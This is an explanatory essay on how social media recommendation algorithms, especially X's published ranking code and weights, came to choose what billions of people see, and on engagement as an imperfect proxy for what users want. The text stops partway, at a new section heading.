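# Social Media Recommendation Algorithms as a Case of Handing Decisions to Machines

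## What people and companies hand over to a feed

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person by predicting how that person will respond to them. Online shops use recommender systems to suggest products, streaming services use them to suggest films, and social media platforms use them to assemble the feed, the stream of posts or videos a user sees. A feed assembled this way is called an algorithmic feed. The usual alternative is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. The operator is the company that runs the recommender system and sets its goals.

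The largest operator is Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on the *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that 3.6 billion people use at least one of its apps each day. Some of them only send messages on WhatsApp, but Facebook and Instagram have at least 2 billion daily users each.

Some writers on AI risk regard the feed as an early case of people ceding decisions to AI, or even as humanity's "first contact" with it. Software now chooses what billions of people see, which users or editors once chose or chronological order determined, and no single decision brought about the change. These writers treat the episode as evidence about what people will do when they can let AI systems make more important choices.

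### From the clock to prediction

Recommender systems are older than social media. In 1979, Elaine Rich built one called Grundy, which asked people questions and suggested books based on their answers. Amazon brought the idea to a mass audience in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social networks adopted it only in the 2010s.

In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes three ways a post can travel. Under the subscription model, it goes to the people who follow its author. Under the network model, those followers can also pass it on to their own followers. Neither Facebook nor Twitter had a button for this at first. Under the algorithmic model, the post goes to whoever the system predicts will respond to it, whether or not they have heard of the author.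 Every large platform mixes the three, but over two decades platforms have shifted their emphasis from subscription to network to algorithm.

Facebook left the clock behind early. By 2010 it ordered its News Feed with a formula called EdgeRank, which in outline was:

priority = affinity × item-type weight ÷ age

Affinity was an estimate of how much the user wanted to hear from the poster. Engineers wrote the rule for it by hand, using factors such as whether the two had recently interacted. The item-type weight was the engineers' guess about which types of post people respond to, so photos, for example, had a higher weight than text. Dividing by age kept new posts near the top. In an invented example, a close friend's photo (affinity 0.9, weight 2) that is six hours old scores 0.3, and an acquaintance's text post (affinity 0.2, weight 1) that is one hour old scores 0.2, so the older photo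 comes first. The feed was therefore roughly newest-first, with exceptions that an engineer could trace to a few numbers.

Facebook dropped EdgeRank around 2011 in favour of machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past behaviour instead of applying a rule that someone wrote. By 2013 the new system used more than 100,000 factors. Such a system predicts engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. It combines its predictions into a score for each post, usually a weighted sum, and ranks the posts by score. Engineers no longer had to specify that photos should rank above text, because the model could learn from the data that one user preferred photos and another preferred text. Narayanan notes that the change left engineers with fewer settings to adjust than EdgeRank had.

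Twitter kept a chronological feed for longer. Until 2016, its users saw tweets and retweets from the accounts they followed in the order they were posted. In February of that year the company, now called X, introduced a ranked timeline so that users would not miss important tweets from people they followed. It has since published its ranking code.

These systems still began from the accounts a user had chosen. The software decided the order of posts, and therefore which ones a person who stopped scrolling after ten minutes would never see. On TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance launched in 2016 and brought to the United States in 2018, the accounts a user follows barely matter. Its main screen, the For You page, draws on all the videos in the app, and the system predicts from a user's behaviour which one she will most want to see next. She does not pick from a menu and only has to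 watch or swipe.

Meta copied the format as Reels, on Instagram in 2020 and on Facebook in 2021. In the *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that decided the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case against Meta, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that both apps now primarily show short videos from strangers, and gave several reasons. Two were competition from TikTok and better AI, but others had little to do with algorithms. Smartphone ownership among Americans rose from 35% in 2011 to 91% in 2024, and mobile data became fast and cheap enough for video. Friend lists had filled up with people whom users no longer knew well. People had also moved so much of their sharing into private messages that Meta's staff wrote of running out of friends' posts to show.

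Companies may not have simply taken the choice away, since people were also posting less publicly and a feed of friends' posts depends on friends posting. The judge thought this decline was both a cause and an effect of the other changes, and the trial record does not separate the two.

### Why operators automated the choice

The standard explanation for ranking feeds is overload. Instagram has reported that by 2016, before it began ranking, its users missed 70% of the posts in their feeds. The companion guide to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*, a quarterly account of what Americans see on Facebook, likewise says that most people have more posts waiting than they could browse in one session. Once a platform also recommends posts from strangers, the pool grows to what Meta describes as trillions of eligible posts, which no staff of editors could sort for each user. Narayanan compares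 the change to search engines replacing hand-built directories of websites, and doubts that a mainstream platform offering only chronological feeds could survive the competition.

Overload is a good reason to sort posts somehow, but a weaker reason to sort them by predicted engagement, which is only one possible rule. Newest-first is another, and has its own biases. The operators also created part of the overload. Someone who follows forty accounts may well get through everything those accounts post, and has to deal with the trillions of other posts only once the operator decides to offer everyone's posts to everyone.

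Companies also have a commercial reason to let an algorithm rank the feed. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, says that people given a chronological feed may engage only half as much and are far less satisfied with the app (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). Australia was then consulting on whether to force platforms to offer such a feed, so Mosseri had a motive to stress its drawbacks. But drops in engagement and satisfaction are easy to believe, and a lot of money is at stake, since Meta's apps took in $59.4 billion in advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

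It is less clear whether users wanted the change. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, but the heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. People who like algorithmic feeds may use social media more, or heavy use of these feeds may lead people to prefer them. A single poll is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

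### How much of the viewing is recommended

In one sense, a recommender system decides nearly all of what users see in an algorithmic feed, because it sets the order of posts, including those from friends. Operators publish a narrower figure, the share of views that go to recommended posts from accounts the user has no connection to. In Facebook's US Feed, this share was 31.9% in the third quarter of 2024, according to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2024). It was 39.0% in the first quarter of 2026 and 36.6% in the second, according to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026). Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of views going to friends' posts fell from 30.6% to 20.2%.

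These percentages leave out advertisements and everything people watch outside the main Feed. They are based on views, and Meta counts a view as soon as a post has covered half the screen for a quarter of a second, so a video that someone flicks past counts as much as one they watch to the end. The figures therefore measure what the software showed people, not reliance, which is the share of a person's choices that follow the system's suggestions.

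The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that in January 2025 Americans spent 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on friends' content. Some of the remaining time went to celebrities, shops and news outlets they follow. But they spent most of their Instagram time on Reels, which are recommended videos that come entirely from accounts the viewer does not follow. On TikTok, users spend over 70% of their time on the For You page.

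The figures for Facebook and Instagram came from Meta's own exhibits. Showing that people no longer used its apps mainly to see friends' posts helped Meta's defence, because if the apps competed with TikTok and YouTube, Meta's share of the market was too small to be a monopoly. The judge accepted the figures after a trial of more than six weeks, though nobody outside the company can measure the same thing.

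The best-known statistic of this kind dates from January 2018, when Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, said that recommendations drove more than 70% of viewing time on the site. YouTube has since added Shorts, its version of the TikTok format, so the number should not be treated as a current figure.

### Three handovers

Users, operators and society at large have each given something up to the feed, and they have not given up the same thing.

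Users have given up choosing what to look at. On older networks they chose which accounts to follow, and those choices determined what appeared. On the For You page they mostly react to what they are shown. Narayanan calculates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half the videos, leaves a record of their reactions to more than half a million videos. Users therefore still have a great deal of influence over what they see, but they exert it through a log of their behaviour, much of it unreflective, and few would describe pausing on a video as a request for more like it.

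Operators have given up editorial judgement over individual posts. A newspaper editor reads each story and decides where it goes, whereas Facebook's engineers decide how much a comment should count relative to a like and which kinds of harmful post to rank lower, and the model then orders each person's feed. Narayanan attributes this partly to engineers' belief that the system should be neutral between posts and that data are a better guide than staff to what users want. Narayanan imagines someone proposing to show more work-related posts during office hours, and an engineer replying that the algorithm will learn this preference by itself if users have it.

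Meta has recently begun to hand some of its engineers' work to software too. Susan Li, its finance chief, said on the company's July 2026 call that a large language model now analyses every public Reels and Feed post on Instagram for things such as topic and tone. The model reads each item much as an editor once did. Li added that AI agents test changes to the ranking, and that launches from these agents had increased over the half-year. Zuckerberg expects the recommender to draw on AI-generated posts too, alongside posts from friends and strangers, so software would make some of the posts as well as choose among them.

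Finally, society lets software allocate public attention. This is a handover only in a loose sense, since no public body ever held the task or agreed to give it up. Many institutions used to do it, each by its own standards. Editors chose the news, for example, and scientists reviewed one another's papers. Narayanan argues that feeds ignore these standards and so weaken the institutions that depend on them. The evidence is strongest for journalism, and the argument is still mostly conjecture for science and the arts.

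The result is also hard to inspect. A critic can buy a newspaper to see what is on its front page, but Facebook has no front page that all users see. By Meta's count, the 20 most viewed posts in the US in the second quarter of 2026 together drew only about 0.03% of Feed views.

### Delegation and control

Delegation means letting another person or a system make a choice one could have made oneself. Users delegate when they let a feed put thirty friends' posts in order, since they could do that themselves. But no user could have searched billions of videos to find one, so in that respect the For You page took over less from its users than the phrase "ceding decisions" suggests. It offered them a new service, and they gave it time they had previously spent elsewhere, including on feeds they had more say in.

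People can delegate a task and keep control of it. A family that uses a travel agent has control if it can set the aim (such as somewhere warm below a certain price), see how the agent chooses (including which hotels pay a commission), overrule a booking it dislikes, and take the task back and book the trip itself.

Setting a feed's aim means deciding what its ranking score rewards. Seeing how it makes choices means being able to find out why one post came above another. Overruling it means removing or promoting a post, or a whole kind of post, against its score. Taking the task back requires a feed that works without the recommender. This is a demanding requirement, since a button for a chronological feed of friends is little use to someone whose friends have stopped posting. Each of these abilities is a matter of degree, and an operator may have one that its users lack.

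How much control users have lost depends on what the feed is compared with. Readers of a printed newspaper could do little more than cancel their subscription. They could not set the editor's aims, sit in on the morning meeting or move a story off the front page. A TikTok user is not badly off by comparison. Twitter's users before 2016 had much more control and had handed over very little. They set the aim by choosing whom to follow, they knew that posts were ordered by time, and they could unfollow anyone who bored them.

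## How a recommender system chooses what to show

X is the only major social network that has published any of its recommender's code, as Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) points out, so its feed is the easiest to study from the inside. Twitter released a first version in 2023. In January 2026 X put a rebuilt system on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It updated the code on 15 May and 13 August, and the August update added the numbers that set how much each kind of reaction counts.

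X (2026) describes how the "For You" feed gathers, scores and selects posts in the README, the explanatory file that accompanies the code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the August code with the help of AI, reports that a single request starts with a few thousand posts, of which 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the feed.

### Finding the candidates

Suppose a user on X follows 300 accounts and has recently liked several posts about bicycle repair. When she opens the For You tab, the software fetches her recent actions and the list of accounts she follows. It then collects candidate posts from two main sources.

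Posts by the 300 accounts come from Thunder, a store of recent posts that X keeps in memory so it can look them up in under a millisecond. *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, a walk-through of the code, says the store goes back 48 hours.

Posts by everyone else are harder to search because there are millions of them, and running a large model on each one every time somebody opens the app would take far too long. X narrows them down with a faster method that relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that act as coordinates for a post or a person in an abstract space. One neural network turns the user and her history into an embedding, and another does the same for each post. The two networks are trained together so that a user's point ends up close to the points for posts she is likely to respond to.

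To measure closeness, the software multiplies the matching numbers in two embeddings and adds up the results, a calculation known as a dot product. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the user's was (0.8, 0.3). A post about punctures at (0.9, 0.1) would get 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75, and a post about a celebrity wedding at (0.1, 0.6) would get 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26, so the post about punctures is the better match. Real embeddings are much longer. Those in the small demonstration model that X released in May have 256 numbers, and what any one of them measures usually has no simple name.

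Engineers call the search for the best matches nearest-neighbour retrieval. It is fast because the software can compute a post's embedding once and reuse it for every user. Large systems also index the embeddings so that a search can skip those far from the user's.

This works even if nobody has labeled the post "cycling" and the user has never heard of its author. Retrieval also rules out far more posts than any later step, cutting the pool from millions to thousands, and a post it misses never gets a ranking score. Most public discussion of X's algorithm is about the scoring, perhaps because it includes numbers that people can quote.

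The August code also draws candidates from SimClusters, which groups accounts into communities by who follows whom. Twitter's older system used SimClusters too. Separate sources supply advertisements and suggested accounts to follow.

Once it has a pool, the software looks up each post's text, author and other details, then filters out duplicates, the user's own posts, posts she has already seen, paywalled posts she cannot open, and anything from an account she has blocked or muted. It removes posts containing a word she has muted, even if the model would have predicted that she would enjoy them. It also filters out old posts. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), puts the cutoff at 48 hours, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found different age limits for different sources and describes a single figure as too simple.

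### Predicting what the user will do

The remaining posts go to a ranking model that X calls Phoenix. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted its code from Grok-1, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI had released publicly. Just as a language model uses a series of words to predict the next one, Phoenix uses a series of the user's past actions, such as likes, replies and shares, to predict what she would do if she saw a particular post.

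The system makes a separate prediction for each action a user might take on a post. The README of May 2026 lists 15 actions, including a like, a reply, a repost, a click on the author's profile, a block and a report. By August the system made about sixty predictions, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, and some were of quantities, such as how many seconds the user would spend looking at the post.

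The model learns to do this from records of what people did. In training, it gets part of a user's history and a post that the user then saw, and predicts the user's reaction. The training software compares the prediction with the actual reaction and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. After enough repetitions, the model can assign a probability to a reaction before it happens.

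Each probability is for one user and one post, so a post with 50,000 likes can get a low score for a user who has no interest in its subject. The score contains no term that adds up likes, but popularity may still affect it indirectly. *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See* describes the model as receiving a post's current engagement counts, so its predictions may change as a post goes from 100 likes in its first hour to 500 in its third.

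X also prevents the model, Phoenix, from comparing candidate posts with one another. Phoenix can use the user's history to score a post, but not the other posts in the batch. A post therefore gets the same score regardless of which posts are processed with it, so X can save scores and reuse them. The August code stores up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, so someone who refreshes the feed immediately may see many of the same posts again.

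The drawback is that the model's scores don't account for repetition. If the ten highest-scoring posts for the user are all about punctures, each still gets its full score, and X has to correct for this afterwards with separate rules.

### The ranking score

X turns the predictions into a single number with a short formula:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability), over all the actions

The company's staff set a weight for each action. (These weights are different from a neural network's learned parameters, which are also called "weights".) An action the company wants more of gets a positive weight, and an action that suggests the user dislikes the post gets a negative one.

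The formula is older than the present model. In 2023, Twitter published the weights for its ranking model of the time, the Heavy Ranker, in the model's README. A repost had a weight of 1. The *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a web page about that release, gives weights of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists others, including 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with and −369 for a report.

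The table applies these weights to two posts, using invented probabilities. Post A could be a pleasant holiday photo and Post B a provocative remark about cyclists.

| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Post A: probability | Post A: contribution | Post B: probability | Post B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
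| Reply | 13.5 | 0.005 | 0.0675 | 0.03 | 0.405 |
| Reply answered by the author | 75 | 0.0005 | 0.0375 | 0.002 | 0.150 |
| Report | −369 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | −0.0369 |
| **Score** | | | **0.175** | | **0.543** |

The user is more than three times as likely to like Post A, but Post B ranks well above it. Nearly all of B's lead comes from the chance that she will reply, and the formula takes no account of whether the reply would be friendly. (Whether such reactions are a good guide to what people want is the subject of the next section.)

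Post B has only a one in 10,000 chance of being reported. If that chance rose to about one in 900 and nothing else changed, B would rank below A. A ranking can therefore depend on how well the model distinguishes between very small probabilities, which is difficult.

Second-hand accounts often get these weights or their source wrong. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, published by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, equates a reply with 27 retweets. Under these weights, a reply counts as much as 27 likes, or 13.5 retweets. *X just open sourced its algorithm* attributes the −369 and the 75 to a leaked file, although Twitter had published them itself.

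### What the current weights mean

X did not include its weights in the January and May releases. The August list, as Antipov reports it, differs a good deal from the list of 2023:

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
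| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

The weight on a reply has fallen from 13.5 to 5, and Antipov's list has no separate weight for a reply that the author answers. With these numbers, Post A from the earlier example scores 0.095 and Post B scores 0.152, so Post B still ranks higher, but by less. If Post A were a useful guide instead of a holiday photo, with a 0.5% chance that the user would copy its link, its score would rise by 0.1 to 0.195, putting it ahead of Post B. The model's predictions for the other actions are the same in both cases, so the order depends on how much weight X has chosen to give a copied link.

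The August weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will do something, not the number of people who have already done it. X added a comment to the code on 14 August to correct a claim, which had spread among readers, that one report cancels out 468 likes. That figure came from dividing the weight for a report (234) by the weight for a like (0.5). X also explained that a report is, on average, more than a thousand times less likely than a like. Reports therefore need a very large weight to make any practical difference. If a user has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report takes away about 0.012.

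The same caution applies to a milder version of the claim, which Social Media Today repeated from Business Insider, that a copied link is worth 40 times as much as a like. The weight is 40 times as large, presumably partly because few people copy links and partly because X values the action. An outsider cannot separate the two reasons without knowing how often people copy links and like posts, and X has not published those rates. The weights are therefore a poorer guide to X's priorities than they appear.

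Time spent looking at a post also counts slightly. In the August code, stopping at a post has a weight of zero, while each predicted second of viewing has a weight of 0.004. Ten predicted seconds would add 0.04, as much as an 8% chance of a like. Viewing time may come to count for more. In October, Musk described models that would better predict how long people view posts and whether they read to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), but X had not explained how much weight these predictions would have relative to the existing ones.

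X changes its weights often, so a weight should be quoted with its date. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, who reads each release with AI help, records five successive values for "not interested" between August and early December: −43.2, −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and −55.72. By then, the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for a click had dropped to 0.274. An engineer can reorder millions of feeds by changing a number in a file, without retraining the model.

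### After the sum

X makes several adjustments to the weighted sum before ordering the posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes these adjustments in sequence.

If the predicted bad reactions outweigh the good ones, the software puts the post's score in a narrow range just above zero, below every post with a positive balance. Another rule can raise one post to around 15th or 16th place in the feed if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and the post has had fewer than 1,000 views.

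The next rule stops prolific authors from filling the feed. An author's best post keeps its full score, the second-best keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a minimum of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow then lose a quarter of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow.

These multipliers can reverse a ranking. Suppose a friend wrote Post A, a stranger wrote Post B, and the stranger already has a higher-scoring post in the same feed. With the August weights, Post B's score falls to 0.152 × 0.75 × 0.625, or about 0.071, so Post A ranks higher with 0.095.

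Finally, a selection step picks high-scoring posts that are not too similar to one another. A setting from 0 to 1 controls the balance between score and variety, and X sets it to 0.65. This avoids showing all ten posts about punctures, but it also leaves out some posts that the model rated highly.

The software keeps the top 50 posts and passes them to a separate system that decides whether to allow each one, hide it behind a warning, or drop it. Fifteen of the 50 are spares that fill the gaps left by dropped posts. The system applies 26 more checks to posts from authors the user does not follow. One of these is a spam detector that X has tuned to catch as much spam as possible, even though it also flags innocent posts. A post can therefore reach an author's followers but appear in nobody else's recommendations, and the author may not know why new readers have stopped arriving.

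To avoid placing advertisements next to posts that might embarrass the advertiser, X's software may rearrange ordinary posts again. It puts suggestions of accounts to follow in the sixth slot.

### From hand-written features to a learned model

Facebook's EdgeRank formula of 2010 relied on engineers' guesses about what users wanted to see. Twitter's 2023 system was much more advanced because a neural network made the predictions, but people still decided what information the network received. *X just open sourced its algorithm* counts hundreds of hand-engineered features in the 2023 system. A feature is an input that an engineer has defined, such as the number of times a user has liked an author's posts in the past month. Someone had to think of each one, write code to calculate it, and keep that code working. Different teams had built these parts of the system over about ten years.

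X writes in its README that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The model is given the sequence of the user's actions and learns which patterns in it are useful. If the number of recent likes for an author helps to predict the next like, the model can learn that in training without an engineer's help. X also gives a practical reason for the change: fewer features mean simpler software for preparing the data.

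The claim is fair as a description of the model's main inputs but overstated for the whole feed, and some of what X removed has come back. SimClusters was part of the 2023 system, was absent from the design X presented in January, and reappeared in August. In July, X began giving more prominence to replies from people a user follows, as Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*. According to Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026), X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said X made the change because staff had noticed that data on mutual follows (pairs of people who follow each other) was "missing from the algo" and that replies had come to feel like a battleground full of strangers.

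A model that learns from behaviour could in principle have worked out who a user's friends were. Either it did not, or it showed their posts less than staff wanted, so staff added a rule. A related rule in the August code raises the weight on a predicted reply from 5 to 20 when a mutual follow writes an original post.

Other operators are also handing more of the process to learned models. In 2016, YouTube's engineers described splitting the process into a quick search and a more careful ranking, and this became the usual design. Some newer systems drop the split. *OneRec* (Deng et al., 2025) describes a single model at the Chinese video app Kuaishou that generates a list of videos directly, and reports a 1.6% rise in viewing time. *PLUM* (He et al., 2025) describes how Google adapted a pretrained language model to produce the identifiers of YouTube videos that a user may want to watch. *PinRec*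 (Badrinath et al., 2025) describes a Pinterest model that lets staff set the balance between outcomes such as saves and clicks when it searches for candidates, so staff now make a choice like X's weighting at an earlier stage. These are companies' accounts of their own systems, and companies have little reason to publish designs that failed. But the accounts come from several firms in two countries, and in all of them a learned model takes over work that used to be split among separate parts.

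### What people still set, and what outsiders cannot see

X's staff, like Facebook's, set general rules and leave individual posts to the model. Those rules cover which reactions the model predicts, how much each one counts, what the filters remove, and how far to discount strangers. Some rules are very specific. One filter keeps certain posts out of recommendations because of Brazilian electoral law, and the list of safety labels includes one for emergency use only. (How freely companies use such powers is a matter for a later section.)

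Staff also choose the training data. According to Antipov, X counts a negative reaction for ranking only if the person came across the post in the home feed. If a group shares a link to a post in a private chat and everyone in it opens the link and reports the post, those reports should not teach the model that ordinary readers dislike it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that a coordinated campaign might still have an effect through moderation or other systems outside the formula.

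X uses AI to apply its newer rules. In November, it added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and a spam check that uses Grok assigns them. X says that predicted replies do not count towards the score of a post with the reply label. Mick could not confirm that this was in force, because the last switch is not in the public code, but thought it likely. If so, X's weights reward authors for replies, while a language model identifies posts that fish for them so that they don't get that reward.

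The public code leaves out much more than that switch. An anonymous page called *What's missing* lists the gaps in the August release, including the trained model's parameters, the indexes it searches, the instructions that X gives to its AI classifiers, the advertising auction, and the method for building a user's action history. X has also replaced the real values of several cutoffs at which a safety rule takes effect with 9.99.

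The missing parameters matter most. The August release lets anyone check that a 3% chance of a reply adds 0.15 to a post's score, but people outside X can't find out whether the live model would predict a 3% chance for that post and user, or why. X has supplied a small trained model and some synthetic data, which are enough to run the software and see that it works, but a model trained on different data would make different predictions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* pointed out, when discussing the 2023 release, that two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets.

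The move to a learned model has made this problem worse. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, notes that earlier versions of the code mentioned Musk's posts and contained measurements that distinguished Republican from Democratic ones. Critics could find those lines and argue about them. The institute argues that a preference for one political side may now exist only in what the model has learned from people's reactions, so no line of code would show it. That concern is reasonable, but reading the code cannot establish whether the live model has such a bias. Researchers would need to test the feed itself.

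X's engineers have the parameters and the data, so they can see far more than outsiders can. They can trace a post's place in a feed to its adjustments, its weights and its sixty or so predictions. But they have difficulty explaining the predictions themselves, a problem Facebook's engineers did not have with EdgeRank. A prediction of 3% comes from a very large number of learned parameters acting together, and an engineer can't read any one of them as a reason for it.

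## How engagement came to stand in for what people want

X's ranking score combines predictions of what a user might do, such as reply to a post or linger over it. X has no record of whether the user was glad to have seen the post, so it cannot train a model to predict that. X and other operators therefore rely on a proxy, usually engagement, which they can measure and use in place of what they want but cannot measure directly.

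### From a company's goals to a score

A social media company wants to keep people entertained so that they go on using the app and seeing ads. As *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out, that goal doesn't help decide which post to show a given user at a given moment. To make that choice, the software needs a number for each post.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes how companies turn broad goals into a ranking score. The paper came out of a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. The company as a whole has goals such as revenue and the number of daily users. A team within it might have six to twelve months to show that people who get its new features use the app more than people who don't. Staff usually test a single change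 for only a week or two, and look at clicks and views. The ranking score itself uses predicted clicks and likes.

Each of these measures is a proxy for the one above it, and staff use it because they can observe it sooner. Companies care a great deal about retention, meaning whether people keep coming back. But finding the weights that maximise retention would take many large, long experiments, and the industry has not settled on a good shortcut.

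Operators do revise their proxies. In 2012 YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and began to maximise a mix of clicks and viewing time. Clicks fell at first, but YouTube reported that retention rose in the long run. (Facebook's change of objective in 2018 belongs to a later section.)

All these measures assume that what people choose shows what they want, an idea economists call revealed preference. Some evidence supports this. Starting in 2016, Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than everyone else. The simplest explanation is that people like what the algorithm picks.

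### Chips and salad

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) offer another explanation in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare the operator to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

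Kleinberg and his co-authors model a user as two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. The impulsive self reacts to the post on the screen and, if the post appeals to it, goes straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing roughly how visits tend to go. The researchers count the reflective self's judgement as what the person really wants.

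The model needs four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of a post to the reflective self, while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could have done in that time.
- *q* is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self wants another.
- *p* is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self, which the authors call "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user gains *v* − *W* from each post, and this lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average. Then she has had enough, but she cannot leave until a post fails to hook her. That takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average, and each costs her *W*. Adding the phases together gives:

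posts viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net value would be negative, she stays away and views nothing. The table uses invented numbers, with *W* = 1 and *v* = 1.5.

| Feed | *p* | *q* | Posts viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
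| As moreish as she will put up with | 0.833 | 0.9 | 15 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish than that | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Not moreish, but interesting for longer | 0 | 0.933 | 15 | 7.5 |

An operator that only counts the posts a user views cannot distinguish a feed worth 7.5 to her from one worth nothing, since she views 15 posts on either. If the operator keeps making the feed more moreish, engagement will climb steadily until she suddenly quits. People who go "cold turkey" like this may have been the heaviest users.

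Moreish posts are often better posts too, and the model can include this by letting *v* rise with moreishness, so that *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*. The net value then climbs from 5 to a peak of 6, when *p* is 0.5 and the user views 11 posts. After that it falls, reaching zero when *p* is about 0.9 and she views between 18 and 19. Engagement is a good guide to what she wants only up to that peak. Proxies usually fail this way when people optimize for them. The first small improvements in the proxy bring real improvements, so people who see this have good reason to keep optimizing.

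The operator in the model wants only to make users happy and has no interest in profit, but it goes wrong because it misreads their behaviour. A charity that ranked people's feeds by what they click on would make the same mistake, so changing the company's incentives would not be enough.

Whether people come back is only a limited guide to how much they value a visit. In the model, a user returns whenever a visit is worth anything at all, so her return does not show whether it was worth 5 or 0.1. An operator that maximises viewing while making sure its users return will end up offering them almost nothing of value.

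The model shows that engagement can mislead, but not how often. It assumes that users can predict how much they will get from a visit, and it leaves out habits that build up over time. One could also dispute the choice to side with the reflective self, since someone who says he wants documentaries but watches comedies every night may simply like comedies.

### What longer experiments found

Companies have found that a ranking change can affect engagement one way in the short run and the opposite way later. Cunningham and colleagues collected two examples. When YouTube lowered the ranking of tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group. Facebook removed some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about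 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active.

A standard test of one or two weeks would probably have led both companies to the wrong decision. The examples also give operators a commercial reason to correct the worst failures of engagement, if they wait long enough to see them. That reason applies only to failures that eventually drive people away.

### Asking users about the posts they were shown

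To find out whether engagement ranking gives people what they want, researchers have to ask them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm selected for each person, and covered the screen so that the person could not read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

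The differences below are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much ratings varied within the chronological feed. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Algorithmic feed compared with chronological feed | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
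| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

By users' own account, Twitter's algorithm barely improved on chronological order, even though it got people to look at many more posts. For political tweets, where the problem is concentrated, it did worse. But the overall difference favours the algorithm, so the study does not support the stronger claim that engagement ranking generally gives people things they don't want.

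The participants came from an online crowd-working site and were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole. But the study compared each person's algorithmic feed with posts from accounts that the same person chose to follow, so people following angry accounts cannot explain the extra anger.

### Comparing the feed with people's values

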